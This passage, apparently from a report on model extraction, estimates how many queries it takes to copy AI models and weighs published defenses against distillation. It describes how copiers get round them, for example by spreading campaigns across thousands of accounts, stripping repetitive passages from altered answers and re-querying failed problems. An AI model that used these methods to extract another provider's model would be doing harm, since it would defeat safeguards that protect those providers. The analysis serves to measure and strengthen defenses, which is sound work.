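Target models are eventually withdrawn. In January 2024, OpenAI withdrew the original Babbage and text-davinci-003, which generated Alpaca's training data. Nobody can now repeat the experiments on these models or test whether a better method would have needed fewer queries.

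### Blocked requests and higher bills

Blocked queries count toward a copier's budget but return no training data. If a provider blocks nine queries in ten, the copier needs ten times as many to collect the same data, even if the target model and training method haven't changed.

Both companies that have published figures on this reported large changes in late 2026. Anthropic wrote on 12 October that early evidence suggested its new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. According to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the company said distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

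If each exchange now yields a tenth to a hundredth as much reasoning, it would take 1.5 billion to 15 billion exchanges to match what Alibaba collected with 151 million. But Anthropic's figure doesn't show that the yield per exchange fell by that much. The total amount harvested would also fall if distillers sent fewer requests, perhaps because they had moved to another provider's model. And Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects, so its figure would also fall if campaigns became better hidden.

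OpenAI's results, published on 20 November, come from a test in which automated attackers adapted their methods to the safeguards. Because OpenAI ran the test itself, the results avoid the problem of undetected campaigns. The figures appear in webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026).

| Reasoning that the attack tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra | Average attempts per success, before and after |
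|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 1.9 → 500 |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 4.4 → 111 |

The fall from 54.0% to 0.2% means 270 times as many attempts for each success. That overstates the effect on a copier, who can use whichever kind of attack works best. The best attack on GPT-6 Astra was to extract reasoning from an earlier request, which took 1.9 attempts per success, while the best on GPT-6.2 Astra was to extract it from the current request, which took 111. A copier therefore needs about 60 times as many attempts for each success.

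Even the figure of 60 holds only if every attack has the same chance of working. The published rates are averages over many attacks. If one attack in a hundred still always worked and the rest never did, the average would be 1%, but a copier who found the working attack would need only one attempt per success. A low average is therefore better evidence that a working attack is hard to find than that it takes many attempts once found.

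The percentages also cover only the extraction of exact reasoning. A copier can still train on final answers and summaries, and OpenAI's figures don't suggest that those became harder to collect. The 54.0% applies to GPT-6 Astra "under its original safeguards", so a later test of the same model could give a different rate, and the model's name alone is not enough to date the figure.

Detection by one company can also raise the budget at another. webindia123 reports that OpenAI gives other providers technical signs of the campaigns it finds, so those providers may block the same networks of accounts.

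A budget stated in dollars can go out of date when a provider changes its prices, even if the number of queries stays the same. According to its documentation, Anthropic charges for some categories of refused request even when Claude has produced no output, and the list of billed categories may change. Suppose a provider charges half a cent to read a request and six cents to answer it, and refuses 99 requests for every one it answers. Each answer then costs 6.5 cents if refusals are free, or 56 cents if the provider charges for reading every refused request.

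### Better starting models

The factors above all increase the number of queries needed to copy a model. Starting from a free model reduces it, because the copier needs to query the target only for what the starting model can't already do.

Copying an image classifier to a given accuracy now takes fewer queries. Using pictures from Stable Diffusion, Shi and colleagues needed 200,000 labels to come within 0.1 points of the accuracy that the older method in the table reached with eight million. That is a 40-fold reduction, although the two attacks had different targets.

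Budgets for GPT-4.1 have also gone out of date. Llama-3.1 8B needed 500 questions to GPT-4.1 to reach 62% on MedQA, but a newer Qwen model with half as many weights reached that score without any. If the two studies ran the test in the same way, the budget for that score fell from 500 questions to zero.

A query budget of zero makes sense only when the goal is to match the original model's task accuracy. A downloaded model that scores as well as GPT-4.1 can still answer a large share of the questions differently, and its owner would have to query GPT-4.1 to find out which ones.

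These comparisons use a fixed target, while the strongest commercial models keep improving, so they don't show that copying the best available model now takes fewer queries. The number of queries needed to match a newly released model depends on its lead over the best free one, and that lead can grow or shrink from one release to the next.

### Defenses with a measured effect

Researchers have tried to make copying take more queries and to measure how many more. An early attempt was the detector that Juuti, Szyller and colleagues described in *PRADA* (2018). It relies on how copiers of the time made their queries. For instance, Papernot and colleagues' method makes each new picture by changing an earlier one by a fixed amount.

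PRADA measures how far each new query is from the same customer's earlier ones. For ordinary customers' pictures, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Pictures made by changing earlier ones by a fixed amount cluster at particular distances, so the distances no longer fit the curve and PRADA raises an alarm. Juuti and colleagues report that it detected every earlier extraction attack they tested, with no false alarms.

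PRADA's design relied on the assumption, accurate in 2018, that copiers lacked a large supply of natural pictures and had to make their own. A year later, Knockoff Nets sent ordinary photographs as queries, with no fixed steps between them for a detector to notice. PRADA also examines one customer at a time, so a campaign spread over thousands of accounts, like those against Claude, leaves much less of a pattern to detect.

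*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense that makes a customer's computer solve a puzzle before each answer but leaves the answers unchanged. The provider uses tools from differential privacy (a mathematical theory of how much an output reveals) to estimate how much information the customer's queries have revealed about the model, and makes the puzzles harder as the total grows. In the experiments, copiers needed up to 100 times as much computing, and ordinary customers up to twice as much.

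This defense makes each query take more work, but the copier needs no more queries than before and gets an equally good substitute. Its effect also depends on the copier's queries looking unusual. A copier who has pictures like those customers send would face similar puzzles to theirs.

Puzzles would matter less for language models, because the answers are already expensive. Suppose an ordinary user's puzzle takes one second to solve, a copier's takes 100 seconds, and a processor costs two cents an hour. Solving puzzles for Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would then take about 4.2 million processor-hours and cost $84,000. If the exchanges were all worked solutions, they would have cost $9.5 million at the list prices used earlier, so the puzzles would add less than 1%.

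The newest of these defenses adds noise to the scores. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, have the provider add a random number to each class's raw score before converting the scores to probabilities. The same amount of noise can ruin one model's answers and hardly affect another's, because some models put much more distance between their first and second choices. Caliber therefore measures noise relative to that distance:

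v = σ² / S²

where σ² is the variance of the noise and S is the model's median gap between its two highest scores. Suppose the gap is 4 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. Then v is 4/16, or 0.25.

A copier can send the same picture several times and average the answers. Averaging M answers divides the variance v by M, and Wang and colleagues proved that no other way of combining them has a better worst case. Reducing v from 0.25 to 0.01 therefore takes at least 25 queries per picture. For 10,000 pictures, that is 250,000 queries, and at a tenth of a cent each the bill would rise from $10 to $250. The provider can also compute the noise from the picture itself, so that the same picture always gets the same noise. Repeating a query then doesn't reduce the noise, and the copier has to find 25 slightly different pictures that the model scores almost identically.

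Wang and colleagues say their proof covers the scores for a single input, not the copying of a whole model. A substitute trained on many pictures of frogs can average out some of the noise across them, even if each picture is sent only once. In their experiments, substitutes were generally worse by roughly the amount the provider had chosen, but the smallest number of queries that would defeat the defense is still unknown.

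Caliber's noise also degrades the service when it is strong enough to spoil a copy, so the provider is meant to apply it only to accounts it already suspects. Caliber therefore depends on detection, but the detector can be less accurate than one used to ban accounts, because a wrongly suspected customer only gets worse answers. The provider can control the drop in accuracy quite precisely. Across more than 30 combinations of model and dataset, the actual accuracy differed from the target by about 1% on average. The language models in these tests answered multiple-choice exam questions, so the results don't show how the noise would affect paragraphs of text.

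Defenses for text have been easier to weaken. *Antidistillation Sampling* uses a small stand-in for the student to estimate which words would be bad to learn from, then makes the teacher more likely to choose them. In the original tests, one setting reduced the teacher's accuracy on grade-school math problems by 20% and the student's by about 40%.

Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same models and the same 5,231 problems. They noticed that the altered answers often contained repetitive passages, and deleted them before training. The student's accuracy rose well above the published figure with no extra queries. The original test was based on the assumption that a copier trains on every answer unedited, which Libon and colleagues found in nearly all work on defenses of this kind, including Jiang's.

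The copier can also send more queries. Suppose the altered teacher solves 70% of the problems, and the copier knows the correct answers, so it can ask again about each problem the teacher got wrong. That takes about 1,570 more queries, or 30% of the original budget. If second attempts succeed as often as first ones, the copier will have correct solutions to 91% of the problems. A defense that looks strong with one query per prompt can therefore look much weaker with a slightly larger budget.

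### What to report with a budget

Libon and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a distillation defense works should specify the number of calls, the number of distinct prompts and the interface. Claims about how many queries it takes to copy a model should include the same details, along with several others.

A query budget should be reported with the date and the exact version of the target. For a commercial model, this now has to be the date the answers were collected, since safeguards can change between releases, and for some Claude models also the date the account was opened. The report should also name the starting model and give its score before any copying, so that readers can tell how much of the copy's performance was there already. Finally, it should give the copy's score on named test data, the target's score on the same data and preferably how often the two agree.

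In one CIFAR-10 result from 2025, 5,000 label-only queries, using pictures from CINIC-10 and a substitute pretrained on ImageNet, gave 82.2% agreement with a classifier that was 93.6% accurate. That figure will still be useful in ten years because anyone can rebuild the target and try to beat it. The count for Alibaba's campaign has no breakdown by version, no record of how many requests returned reasoning and no score for the student, so it can be compared with other rows in the table only by size.
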